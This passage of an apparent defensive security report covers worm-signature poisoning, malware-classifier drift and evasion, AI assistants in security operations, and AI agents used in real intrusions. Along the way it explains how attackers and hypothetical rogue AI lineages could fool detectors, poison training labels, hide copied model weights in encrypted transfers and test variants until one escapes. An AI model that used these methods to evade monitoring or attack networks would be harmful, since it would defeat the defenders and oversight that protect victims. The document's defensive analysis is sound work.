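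One way to mislead a signature learner is to add useless patterns that look essential to the worm. Suppose a worm has 100 of them, and each copy includes any given one with a probability of 90 percent. A learner that requires every pattern common to its samples will keep many useless ones by coincidence. After ten samples, its signature would match only about 3 percent of later copies, because most would lack at least one required pattern. After 50 samples, it would match about 95 percent. A learner that needs five copies of an ordinary worm would therefore need ten times as many of this one, and the worm would keep spreading while the defender collected them.

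An attacker can also put the useless patterns into every copy and then drop one each time the defense distributes a new signature. With ten patterns, the defender has to go through the countermeasure cycle ten times. The attacker prepared all ten changes in advance, so the adaptation time A is close to zero for each. A lineage could inherit this kind of adaptation from a single ancestor.

In another attack from 2006, each infected machine deliberately adds noise by sending decoy connections along with the real ones. Autograph treats everything from a flagged address as suspicious, so it would pool the decoys with the worm. Polygraph tried to handle stray samples by grouping similar ones, but an attacker can build each decoy to resemble one particular copy of the worm, so that the groups form around the wrong patterns. An attacker can also try to make a learner block harmless traffic, so that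 the defense itself causes an outage.

### A lower bound on mistakes

Later systems resisted some of these attacks, but Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that no learner that works by extracting patterns from samples could resist them all. They treat a signature as a set of byte patterns that must all be present, such as the two short patterns they give for the Lion worm. Their results also cover more complex signatures built from such patterns.

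The argument works like a guessing game. Suppose an exploit really needs n patterns, and for each of them the attacker can supply decoys, so that r candidates look equally plausible. The attacker sends a connection that contains half of the candidates for one pattern and all the candidates for the others. It is a working attack only if the real pattern is in the half that was sent, and nothing in the earlier samples tells the learner whether it is. In the worst case, the learner decides wrongly. When it finds out the truth, it can rule out only half of the candidates, and the attacker repeats the trick with the rest. The learner can therefore be made to err log₂ r times for each pattern, which adds up to

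n log₂ r mistakes.

For three patterns with 1,000 candidates each, this comes to about 30 mistakes. A learner that decides at random would make about half as many on average, since the attacker can't predict its choices.

A defense that updates its signatures once per countermeasure cycle would let the attacker use each miss for a whole cycle. If all 30 mistakes are misses, the attacker gets about 12 hours in total with a 25-minute cycle, and 30 days with the hypothetical hospital's 24-hour cycle. The 30 mistakes might be harmless on a network where the learner gets immediate feedback on whether it was right.

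A ban on false positives makes this much worse. A learner that must never block harmless traffic can block a connection only when it is certain the connection is an attack. The attacker can then leave out one decoy at a time, so that each miss rules out only one candidate signature. In the same example, the learner could miss 2,997 attacks. A defender who can tolerate occasional false positives needs far fewer samples to find the right signature.

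The bound assumes that the attacker knows roughly how the learner works and has decoys that the learner can't distinguish from the real patterns. If only four candidates are plausible for each pattern, the bound falls from 30 to 6. The proof also assumes that the learner uses only features the attacker can manipulate, so it does not apply to a defender who studies the flaw itself and works out what any exploit of it must contain.

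### Why the fast worms faded

Automatic signatures probably did little to end the worm period. EarlyBird protected part of one campus, Autograph ran on recorded traffic, and in 2006 Newsome and colleagues still knew of no widely deployed system. By then, fast worms had become rarer for other reasons. In August 2004, Microsoft released a Windows XP update that turned on the firewall by default. More computers installed patches automatically, and home routers blocked uninvited connections. Many attackers also turned to making money, which favored quiet networks of hijacked machines over outbreaks that made the news.

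Default firewalls were so effective because the growth rate β in the epidemic formula is proportional to N, the number of vulnerable machines that a worm can reach. If firewalls had hidden 99 percent of the machines that Slammer attacked, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to 14 minutes, and even Autograph's 25 minutes would have been fast enough. In 2003 Moore and colleagues had doubted that prevention alone would suffice. They were partly right, since the worm Conficker spread to millions of Windows machines from late 2008 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched that October.

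### What language models change

Defenders who use language models to write detection rules can avoid some of the weaknesses of the early signature-learning systems. Singh and colleagues describe rules that detect attempts to exploit a flaw instead of a particular worm. For Slammer, such a rule might block every packet longer than 100 bytes sent to the port the worm used, which would stop any variant that exploited the same flaw. A defender could install the rule before an outbreak, but in 2004 an expert had to analyze each flaw by hand to write one. A language model that can draft the rule from a published description of the flaw would remove much of the delay caused by manual analysis, and the 2008 bound would not apply because the model would not be learning from samples chosen by the attacker. If the model drafts rules from captured traffic instead, the attacker again controls what it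 learns from.

However quickly such rules are written, they are useful only if they match the attacks and leave harmless traffic alone, the two qualities that Kim and Karp measured. Someone has to test each rule against ordinary traffic, as the hospital tests its patches, and testing can take longer than drafting.

Self-copying AI agents would also give the old detectors much less repeated traffic to detect. Slammer sent 4,000 scans per second from each machine, and this volume made the repeated content easy to find. The worm built by Guan and colleagues attempted a break-in about once every two and a half hours in each run, and it tailored its attacks to the target machine. A system that needs five similar samples might wait most of a day to see five attacks, and those might have little in common. The slower pace does give defenders more time than they had in 2003.

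Model weights are one thing that such agents may have to send unchanged with every copy. In the chain of copies built by Air and colleagues, every machine received the same file of many gigabytes. A monitor like EarlyBird could in principle recognize parts of that file as it moved between machines, but ordinary encrypted file transfer would hide the contents and leave only the size of the transfer visible.

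## Malware classifiers that lose accuracy as malware changes

A malware classifier learns from many files labeled malicious or harmless which combinations of properties tend to go with malware. Unlike the worm signature learners, it doesn't depend on a fixed fragment, and it can flag a file that nobody has seen before. Its accuracy falls as new malware becomes less like the malware it learned from, a problem researchers call concept drift.

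### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Drebin, a 2014 classifier for Android malware, is a simple example. It lists each app's properties, such as the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. Training gives every property a weight, positive if the property is more common in malware and negative if it is more common in harmless apps. To judge a new app, Drebin adds up the weights of its properties and flags the app if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose that sending text messages has a weight of 0.9, starting up with the phone has a weight of 0.4, and using a popular advertising library has a weight of −0.6. An app with all three properties scores 0.7.

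Drebin's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. If criminals switch from making money through text messages to another scheme, their apps score lower and Drebin misses more of them.

The labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. Android malware researchers commonly label an app malicious if at least four products flag it and harmless if none does. They discard the apps in between, so their tests leave out many of the doubtful cases.

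To score a classifier, they often use F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious files that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

### Tests that include the future

Researchers usually test a malware classifier by shuffling all the files, training it on nine tenths of them, and testing it on the rest. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so after shuffling, the training set will contain relatives of most test files, including relatives that appeared later, which a detector in use could not have learned from.

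In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) set three rules for a realistic test. Every training file must be older than every test file. The malicious and harmless files in each test period must come from the same months, because otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must match the share in actual use, which they estimate at about 10 percent for Android.

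The last rule matters because precision depends on the share of apps that are malicious. If a classifier judges 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, and catches 48 of those while wrongly flagging 16 harmless apps, its precision is 75 percent, its recall 48 percent and its F1 0.59. If the same classifier judges 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, it still catches 48 percent of the malware, or 432 apps, but wrongly flags only about two harmless ones. Its precision rises to more than 99 percent and its F1 to 0.65. On this second set, a program that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.95.

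Pendlebury and colleagues retested Drebin and MaMaDroid, another Android classifier, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. With a realistic share of malware, but with apps from all three years mixed in both training and testing, Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin's F1 fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99, in a test where 86 percent of the apps were malware.

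### Area under time

A single F1 for two years of testing conceals when the errors happened. The same study therefore proposed a measure called area under time, or AUT. The tester calculates a score f for each of N months, averages each month with the next, and then averages the results:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(month k) + f(month k + 1)]/2.

If F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months, the averages of neighboring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, and the AUT is the mean of those averages, 0.62. A classifier that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1.

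Classifiers with the same AUT can still differ in ways that matter to defenders. A classifier that scores a steady 0.62 has the same AUT as the one in the example, but anyone who retrains every two months should prefer the one that starts at 0.9. In the retest, a deep-learning classifier had a higher AUT than Drebin over 24 months (0.64 against 0.58), but Drebin was better for the first few months.

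The deep-learning advantage did not last either. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps and four years of test data. A similar deep-learning classifier scored 0.64 to Drebin's 0.61 over the first two years, but over all four years the two were nearly level, at 0.49 and 0.50.

### How quickly accuracy falls now

Newer and larger collections confirm the decline for Android. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, gathered about a million apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained several classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The best performer in the first years was LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees:

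| Apps tested | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

The classifier didn't become more suspicious of harmless apps. It simply stopped recognizing malware.

The figures for the last period are less reliable than they look because the collection has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025. It has 44,640 harmless apps from 2025, so a false-positive rate of 1.3 percent means about 580 false alarms, and F1 would be below 0.1 even if the classifier caught all 23 malicious apps. Accuracy also varied widely from year to year and was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018. In an older Android collection that Haque and colleagues tested for comparison, F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 and then stayed there.

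Windows malware seems to change more slowly than Android malware. Kan and colleagues found much less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps, and suggest that the slower development of Windows is one reason. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 52 weeks of files up to September 2024, most of them for Windows, and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.5 percent of the malware while flagging 1 percent of the harmless files.

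That result is weak evidence about new kinds of malware, because the test contained so few examples. Families with at least ten files in the test period and none in the training period accounted for 2,709 malicious files, less than 1 percent of the total. The researchers also removed near-duplicates only within each week, so a test file could closely resemble a training file from an earlier week. Real detectors also encounter many such repeats, which is why they do well on average.

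Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had detected at first. The classifier had a 4.6 percent chance of scoring a random one of these files below a random harmless file, about 15 times the chance in the ordinary test. They prefer another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.997 in the ordinary test to 0.90 for new families and 0.57 for the undetected files. Part of that drop occurred because malicious files made up half of the ordinary test but only 1 percent of the test of new families and 2 percent of the test of undetected files.

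A rogue AI lineage that rewrote its program for each copy would produce many files without close relatives. Such files are already common in the Android collection, where malware that belonged to no larger family made up 3 percent of the malicious apps from 2013 and 84 percent of those from 2021. The family labels come from antivirus names, so some of that rise may reflect worse naming rather than more varied malware.

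### Drift and deliberate evasion

Drift would happen even if no malware author knew that classifiers existed, because Android gains new functions, developers of harmless apps switch libraries, and criminals find new ways to make money. In adaptive evasion, an attacker deliberately changes malware in response to a particular detector. Pendlebury and colleagues describe such attacks as an artificially induced worst case of drift.

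When planning repairs, a defender can roughly predict future drift from past drift, and a classifier that learns from recent files can catch up with it. Evasion is harder to predict from past cases because the attacker's next step depends on how the defender repairs the classifier.

Collections of real malware contain both files designed to evade detection and files that evade it by chance, and rarely show which is which. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android trojan that deliberately obscures the file in which an app declares its components. *Trident* (2026), a paper on detection with language models, notes that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. Some of the 6,315 initially undetected files probably came from developers who had done this. Others may have gone undetected by chance, since a few files among millions will slip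 past every product.

An attacker who can test malware against a detector can keep trying variants until one escapes. If every new variant had an independent 5.5 percent chance of escaping a classifier that catches 94.5 percent of malware, the attacker would have an even chance of success after about 13 variants. An AI agent that needed five minutes per variant could produce and test that many in about an hour. But a real classifier's mistakes are not independent, so it may catch every variant of a well-known family and miss an unfamiliar program on the first try. A variant that escapes the classifier must also still work and get past the defender's other protections. One hour is therefore only an illustrative value for A.

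Most research on repairing classifiers has not included an opponent of this kind. *Trident* and the Android studies measure accuracy on files whose authors had no access to the classifier under test. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) points out that the designers of existing continual-learning detectors, which update themselves on a stream of new files, did not consider attacks. It tests AdvDA, the best of these detectors when labels are scarce, against white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker has the model and can calculate which changes to a file would lower its score. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and usually needs more attempts to find a variant that escapes detection, so A depends partly on how much of the detector the attacker can see.

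### The repair loop

The cycle of updating a classifier as malware changes has six steps: detecting the drift, setting aside files the classifier is uncertain about, labeling some of them, retraining, testing and deployment.

Drift is difficult to notice because a defender can't calculate accuracy without labels. Defenders can look for it indirectly by checking whether new files still look like the old ones. Haque and colleagues had a neural network place similar apps near each other, then measured each new app's distance from the center of the nearest known group. They counted an app as drifted if its distance differed from the typical one by more than 3.5 times the usual variation in that group. This check can run automatically and immediately, but it will miss malware that has changed to look like a known harmless app.

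**Setting files aside** avoids relying on unreliable labels. Transcend, a method from 2017, and its successor Transcendent compare each new file with the training examples that have the label the classifier proposes for it. If the proposed label is "malicious" and only 2 of 100 known malicious files fit it as badly as the new file, the new file scores 0.02. Files that score below a preset threshold go into quarantine for a person to check.

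The benefit of rejection depends on the classifier. In the two-year Android test, rejection with Transcend's method raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72 and sent 10,283 of about 72,000 apps to quarantine. It lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28, probably because MaMaDroid was often confident when it was wrong. In a four-year test, Kan and colleagues found that Transcendent raised the AUT from 0.50 to 0.54 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.61 for the deep-learning classifier. It quarantined 29,391 apps for Drebin and 35,127 for the deep-learning classifier, about 15 and 17 percent of the apps tested, and someone still had to make a decision about each one.

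**Labeling** a small, well-chosen sample goes a long way against ordinary drift. In an approach called active learning, people label only the files about which the classifier is least certain, and the classifier then retrains on them. Pendlebury and colleagues repeated this every month for two years:

| Apps labeled per month | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
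| 150 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 3,000 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For Drebin, labeling 30 apps a month, or 1 percent of them, brought more than half of the improvement that labeling them all would have brought. An analyst can review an estimated 80 files a day. *SEED* (2026), a study of learning on a small labeling budget, also uses this estimate. At that rate, one analyst would label 30 apps in a morning, 150 in two days, and all 3,000 in more than a month of working days.

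Labeling a small share of apps helps less when the drift continues for longer. In the four-year test, labeling 1 percent gave Drebin slightly less than half of the possible improvement. Even retraining on every app each month left its AUT at 0.79, compared with an F1 of 0.85 for the shuffled test. These studies also used samples of the app stream. The archive they drew on had collected more than 8.5 million apps by early 2019, or very roughly 80,000 a month, so labeling 1 percent would take about 800 labels a month. Defenders might need fewer if the number required depends on how many new kinds of malware appear rather than how many files do.

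Retraining mostly takes computation. The defender can train a new model on all the data or continue training the old one on the new labels. Continuing takes less computation but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses its ability to recognize older examples. *SEED* notes that old malware families and patterns persist and reappear, so a classifier that recognizes only recent malware can miss older malware when it returns.

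### What stays slow

Reliable labels take time because antivirus products change their verdicts as their makers learn more. According to earlier research that Pendlebury and colleagues cite, the verdicts settle only after about a year. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days and scanned again before they accepted a file as harmless. If they had decided earlier, all 6,315 of their hard files would have entered the training data labeled as harmless.

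Of the 369,906 malicious apps in Haque and colleagues' collection, fewer than 1 percent now count as harmless on VirusTotal. Among those from 2017, the share is 5 percent, and nearly a quarter have lost more than half of their detections. The choice of threshold changes far more labels than time does. If ten antivirus products have to agree instead of four, 58 percent of the apps lose their malicious label.

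A classifier that learns only from labels at least 30 days old is always at least 30 days behind. If C is 30 days, a lineage that adapts in 8.5 days, the fastest of the earlier estimates for 33-hour generations, would always have a working variant. A lineage that relied on selection alone would take 199 days to adapt and would have a working variant 15 percent of the time, the lowest share among the estimates. Analysts can label an urgent file sooner by examining it by hand, but *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* reports that neither manual analysis nor running files in an isolated test environment scales to the number of new files.

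Regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work, also takes time. The new model must still recognize old malware families and avoid flagging harmless software. To be 95 percent sure that it wrongly flags fewer than one harmless file in 1,000, a tester needs to run it on about 3,000 harmless files with no false alarms, and those files must resemble the ones that customers use. Retraining can easily increase false alarms. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10 to 25 percent, the classifier missed 1,036 fewer malicious apps over two years but flagged 1,191 more harmless ones.

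As with the signature learners, an attacker can also try to corrupt the training data. Anyone can submit a file to a public scanning service, and a malicious file that every product misses looks harmless until somebody corrects its label.

Active learning adds two weak points. It directs analysts to the files that confuse the classifier, so an attacker could use up the labeling budget by submitting many confusing but harmless files. An analyst who labels 80 files a day would need ten working days to label 800 of them. Wrong labels also do the most damage on confusing files. Haque and colleagues cite research in which even a few label errors substantially reduced accuracy when the errors depended on the properties of the file, as they would if they were concentrated among ambiguous files. Autograph discarded content that came from only one sender, and defenders of a classifier could similarly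 limit how many training files they accept from one source. They could also keep a set of trusted files that outsiders can't add to, and reject any update that performs worse on that set. Both precautions take time or leave out useful data, so a defender who wants to retrain daily will be tempted to skip them.

### Retraining against an opponent who tests

In the tempo model used so far, new variants appear every A hours whatever the defender does. An opponent who tests against the updated classifier behaves differently. The opponent needs A hours after each update to find a variant that gets past it, and that variant then works for the C hours until the next update. The exposed share of time becomes

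C/(A + C).

If the opponent needs one day to evade an update (A) and the defender's update cycle takes 30 days (C), the defender is exposed 97 percent of the time. Even a cycle ten times faster reduces this only to 75 percent. A one-day cycle reduces it to 50 percent, and a one-hour cycle to 4 percent. But if the opponent needs only an hour, a one-day cycle leaves the defender exposed 96 percent of the time. The formula assumes that each update stops the latest variant and that the opponent always finds another. The defender is exposed less if some updates last because the opponent runs out of easy changes.

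The result depends only on the ratio of C, the defender's time, to A, the opponent's time, so doubling A helps the defender as much as halving C. Doubling A may be easier. A lineage can copy a classifier installed on customers' computers and test variants against it in private. If the classifier runs on the defender's servers instead, the lineage sees only its verdicts, and the defender can limit how many it gives. The lineage would then have to test its variants on live defenses, where each failure could raise an alert and give the defender a new sample. This protection weakens if a similar detector is publicly available, since a variant that escapes one may escape the other.

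Faster retraining is therefore a good answer to concept drift, and a few dozen to a few hundred labels a month can recover much of the lost accuracy. It does not beat an opponent who can freely test against each new version, unless the defender can label, retrain, check and deploy faster than the opponent can test. A defender relying on a classifier alone is unlikely to manage this, because reliable labels often take a month or more. Against such an opponent, the defender gains more from hiding the updated model and from barriers that don't depend on recognizing the file, such as the hospital's rule that its file-transfer server may not connect to radiology.

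## AI assistants in security operations centers

Analysts still have to triage whatever a classifier or a monitoring rule flags. Since 2023, companies have sold assistants built on language models for this work. These assistants summarize the events behind an alert, explain what a suspicious script does, and suggest what to check next. Some newer products investigate alerts automatically.

Studies of these assistants mostly measure the time spent on a single alert. Defense against an intruder depends on the time to containment, from the first entry until the intruder can no longer act. An assistant can halve the time per alert while barely changing the time to containment.

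### Trials of the assistants

Microsoft ran the first controlled trials of AI security assistants, using its own product, Security Copilot. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Microsoft Security Copilot* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2023) describes them. Participants summarized an incident, analyzed a script, wrote a report and chose a response, with or without the assistant, in a security console set up for the experiment. Microsoft reported that novices were 26 percent faster and 44 percent more accurate with the assistant. Experienced analysts were 22 percent faster but only 7 percent more accurate, perhaps because they already got most answers right.

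Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu then studied live operations. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), they report that organizations that adopted the assistant resolved security incidents in 30 percent less time on average. They caution that they can't show the assistant caused the difference. An organization that buys a new tool may also be hiring analysts or cleaning up its alert rules. The average also covers every incident, most of them presumably minor, so it is weak evidence about the rare case in which someone has to evict an intruder.

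*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported a larger speedup. In the study, 148 analysts investigated two simulated alerts, and those who used an AI agent finished 45 to 61 percent faster and were 22 to 29 percent more accurate. Dropzone AI, which makes the agent, paid for the study, so all these speed figures come from research funded by the tool's seller.

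*LLMs in the SOC* (2025) is a study by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which does not sell AI security assistants. It covers 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked a language model over ten months, but it did not measure speed. The analysts mostly wanted help reading commands or wording their reports. They asked for a recommendation in only about 4 percent of the questions, so they kept the decisions for themselves.

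### What a faster alert is worth

In the hypothetical hospital, triage and the decision to disconnect radiology took three hours of the 24-hour countermeasure cycle. If an assistant cut those three hours by 26 percent, it would save 47 minutes, or 3 percent of the cycle. A 61 percent cut, the Cloud Security Alliance's best result, would save an hour and 50 minutes, or 8 percent. Hugging Face saved far more time by using a language model after the July attack, but it saved that time on reconstructing what had happened.

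This calculation assumes that an analyst opens the alert at once. In an overloaded center, alerts wait in a queue, and faster work shortens the wait much more than it shortens the work. Suppose the analysts can clear 10 alerts an hour and 9.5 arrive. If arrivals and handling times vary at random, a standard result for queues gives the average time from an alert's arrival to its clearance:

1 / (alerts cleared per hour − alerts arriving per hour).

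The average time here is two hours. If an assistant cuts the work on each alert by 26 percent, the analysts can clear 13.5 alerts an hour, and the average falls to 15 minutes. A modest speedup can therefore help a center near its limit a great deal, while a center with idle analysts gains only the minutes saved on each alert.

The center could get the same 15 minutes without AI by turning off the rules that produce the least useful 37 percent of its alerts, which would reduce arrivals to six an hour. It would then miss anything those rules might have caught.

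### The attackers' clock

The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The average was 1 hour and 58 minutes when the company introduced the measure in 2018, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and the average covers only the intrusions it saw.

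The company used to recommend detecting an intruder within 1 minute, investigating within 10 and removing the threat within 60. A team that met these targets would take more than twice as long as the average attacker needed to reach a second machine.

Between May and August 2026, CrowdStrike found four previously unknown groups that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in attacks. One of them compromised at least 15 medical organizations in Argentina. It ran a pair of agents, one choosing tasks and the other carrying them out. When a defense blocked the first break-in attempt, the agent changed tactics after 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later, it had five password hashes from a domain controller, the server that manages accounts for a Windows network. Hashes are scrambled forms of passwords, and attackers can often use them in place of the passwords themselves.

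The 29 seconds measure only how soon the agent tried something else. Its second approach took about 17.5 minutes to produce stolen credentials, which is a better estimate of the adaptation time, A. By the formula for an opponent who answers each countermeasure, C/(A + C), the hospital's 24-hour cycle (C) would leave it exposed 99 percent of the time. Halving that exposure would require a 17.5-minute cycle.

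One case is weak evidence of a typical A. The agent also switched between known techniques rather than inventing new ones, so a defender who had closed the other routes might have stopped it for much longer. Its advantage was speed. CrowdStrike estimates that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person issues a few dozen.

### Nineteen hours at a Dutch institute

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a mostly volunteer organization that looks for flaws in other people's software and warns the owners. On the evening of 21 September 2026, an attacker got into its network through two flaws in its helpdesk software, Zammad, that the developers did not yet know about. WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026) summarizes the full reconstruction that DIVD and the security company Merlon published on 25 November.

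The attacker used ARTEX, a free tool built for authorized security testing. Its user names a target and connects a language model, and the agent chooses each step itself. When an administrator logged in to Zammad, the agent took over the session within 1.3 seconds. A second flaw soon gave it full control of the server. The agent wrote 990 scripts in about 26 hours, whereas DIVD would expect a person to write a few dozen at most.

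DIVD called the AI agent's attack "loud and very very messy", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). At one point the agent was guessing passwords while trying to intercept traffic, and the guessing spoiled the interception attempt.

The reconstruction puts the alarm 15 minutes after entry. An earlier Symantec analysis, which the company's Dick O'Brien presented at a conference in Dublin, puts it at 19 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Both accounts agree that DIVD took 19 hours to begin its response and nine more to shut the attacker out.

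| Change to DIVD's response (Symantec's figures) | Hours to containment | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | – |
| Instant detection | 28.0 | 1% |
| Response begins ten times sooner after the alarm | 11.2 | 60% |
| Containment work ten times faster | 20.2 | 29% |
| Earlier response and faster containment | 3.1 | 89% |

Even the last row is more than six times CrowdStrike's 29 minutes.

(The dates in the press differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* has DIVD noticing suspicious activity on 24 September. The list of cases that DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, keeps online shows the case starting on 22 September and a first public post on the 24th, which fits a response that began the day after the break-in.)

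Whether an AI assistant would have shortened the 19-hour delay depends on what caused it. The alarm went off in the evening at an organization staffed mainly by volunteers, so it may be that nobody looked at it until the next day. In that case, an agent that investigated at night, closed the suspicious session and woke an administrator, as WATTBA proposes, would have removed most of the delay, but so would an ordinary alarm on somebody's phone. If people had read the alert and were unsure what to do, a written summary might have helped, but somebody would still have had to decide.

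The agent took the session in 1.3 seconds, too fast for any response to stop it. DIVD had already split its network into closed-off segments, and it credits this and its staff's work after detection with keeping the attacker from going deeper. The attacker still took almost 49,000 email addresses and the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk tickets.

### The case against answering speed with speed

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues that AI assistants address the wrong part of the problem.

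Attacks that run without people are old, as Slammer shows. But after the first break-in, intruders still looked for passwords and moved from machine to machine by hand. Hutchins thinks criminals left this part manual because they were succeeding without automation, and that a simple script could do it on most networks. He also points out that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so generative AI can't explain the whole trend.

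The 29 minutes then have to cover everything from the first alert to containment. Many security operations centers can't order a machine or an account shut off. They pass the incident to other departments, which discuss what to do, and the process can take days. Hutchins writes that if remediation takes 30 minutes, an average human attacker outruns even an AI that sorts alerts in a millisecond. He estimates that a real language model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to work through attack data the length of his article.

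Hutchins would remove the discussion for alerts that are almost never false. His main example is the theft of credentials from a computer's memory. When someone logs in to a Windows machine remotely, the machine may keep a hash of that person's password, and an intruder who copies it can log in elsewhere as that person. Ordinary users almost never set off this alert by accident, so Hutchins wants it to immediately cut the machine off from the network and lock the account. The products that most companies already run can do this without AI. The action is pre-authorized, and staff can reverse it by reconnecting the computer, but they can't undo a ransom attack. The outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare help show how often such a rule may misfire before it does more harm than good.

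Locking the account matters as much as isolating the machine, because an evicted attacker can use stolen passwords to get back in. Shared passwords similarly allowed the second wave of Guan and colleagues' worm.

Hutchins thinks the best defense is to leave attackers nothing to steal. Windows can keep password hashes in a protected area that an intruder on the same machine can't read. A tool called LAPS gives every machine a different administrator password, so one stolen password doesn't open them all. Most office computers never need to connect to each other directly, so a firewall can block those connections. These measures work equally well however fast the attacker moves. In the tempo model, they lengthen A, and automatic isolation shortens C.

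His account of why defenses fail is more favorable to AI triage than his conclusion is. He blames many failures on floods of false alerts, which create backlogs that give the attacker time. Faster triage cuts waiting times most when there is a backlog. He would reply that language models often give up accuracy for speed, and that the center should collect fewer useless alerts. In the trials that timed analysts, those who used an assistant were more accurate, but the trials did not test assistants working alone, and the companies selling the assistants paid for the trials.

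His rule also covers only alerts with one plausible meaning, and the hospital's large file transfer had more than one. An AI system that could settle such cases in a minute would be useful even to a defender who had followed all of Hutchins's advice. The Dutch counterterrorism and security coordinator, the NCTV, expects more of AI than Hutchins does. It writes that defenders may come to need AI as attacks speed up, according to Nieuws.nl's *NCTV waarschuwt*.

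### Intrusions reported since September

Within two months of Hutchins writing that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare, the claim was hard to maintain. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, describes campaigns since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and telecom companies, in which some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers. Lahousse's *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and CrowdStrike counted three times as many intrusions involving AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

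The cost argument has weakened too. Hutchins based his estimate on tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview against a simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute had left undefended. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, and he calculates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough to hire several human attackers. But in a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, ARTEX took over an outdated GitLab server, which stores a company's program code, in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). Taking over one neglected server is a much smaller task than taking over a network, but intrusions often start with such a server.

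He was more accurate about methods. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers use ARTEX to speed up what they were already doing, mainly scouting networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. Lahousse likewise concludes that attackers have become faster and cheaper rather than smarter, and that they mostly get in through passwords, administration pages and known flaws. At least seven South Korean financial companies lost customer data to such attacks, and the banks among them lacked protections such as two-step login, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Hacken zonder vakkennis*. Two-step login is the sort of basic measure Hutchins has in mind.

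The FBI alert shows both the value and the limits of automatic blocking. Protection software on the machines stopped several attempts to reach domain controllers with stolen credentials, by the techniques Hutchins describes. But the agents also listed Windows machines that had no CrowdStrike software. An automatic rule protects only the machines it runs on, and an agent can easily search for the others. Similarly, a worm in the 2003 simulations kept spreading along the few paths without filters.

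The agents also read passwords out of LAPS, a tool that stops one stolen password from opening every machine. LAPS keeps the passwords where authorized accounts can look them up, so an intruder who captures such an account gets them all. Hardening with such a tool also requires deciding who may read the stored passwords.

At the security company Barracuda, an attack was over before anyone noticed it. Barracuda had given a supplier a key to its cloud systems for a project and had not revoked it afterwards. Someone who had broken into the supplier in October first used the key on 1 November, and within a day had moved from cloud accounts to the company's source code and the servers that run its services. An employee noticed something odd on 4 November. Detection was the slow stage, unlike in the DIVD case, so a faster response would not have helped. A rule for stolen Windows passwords does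 not detect a stranger using a valid key, and an assistant cannot speed up the response to an alert that nobody has seen. Revoking the key would have prevented the attack.

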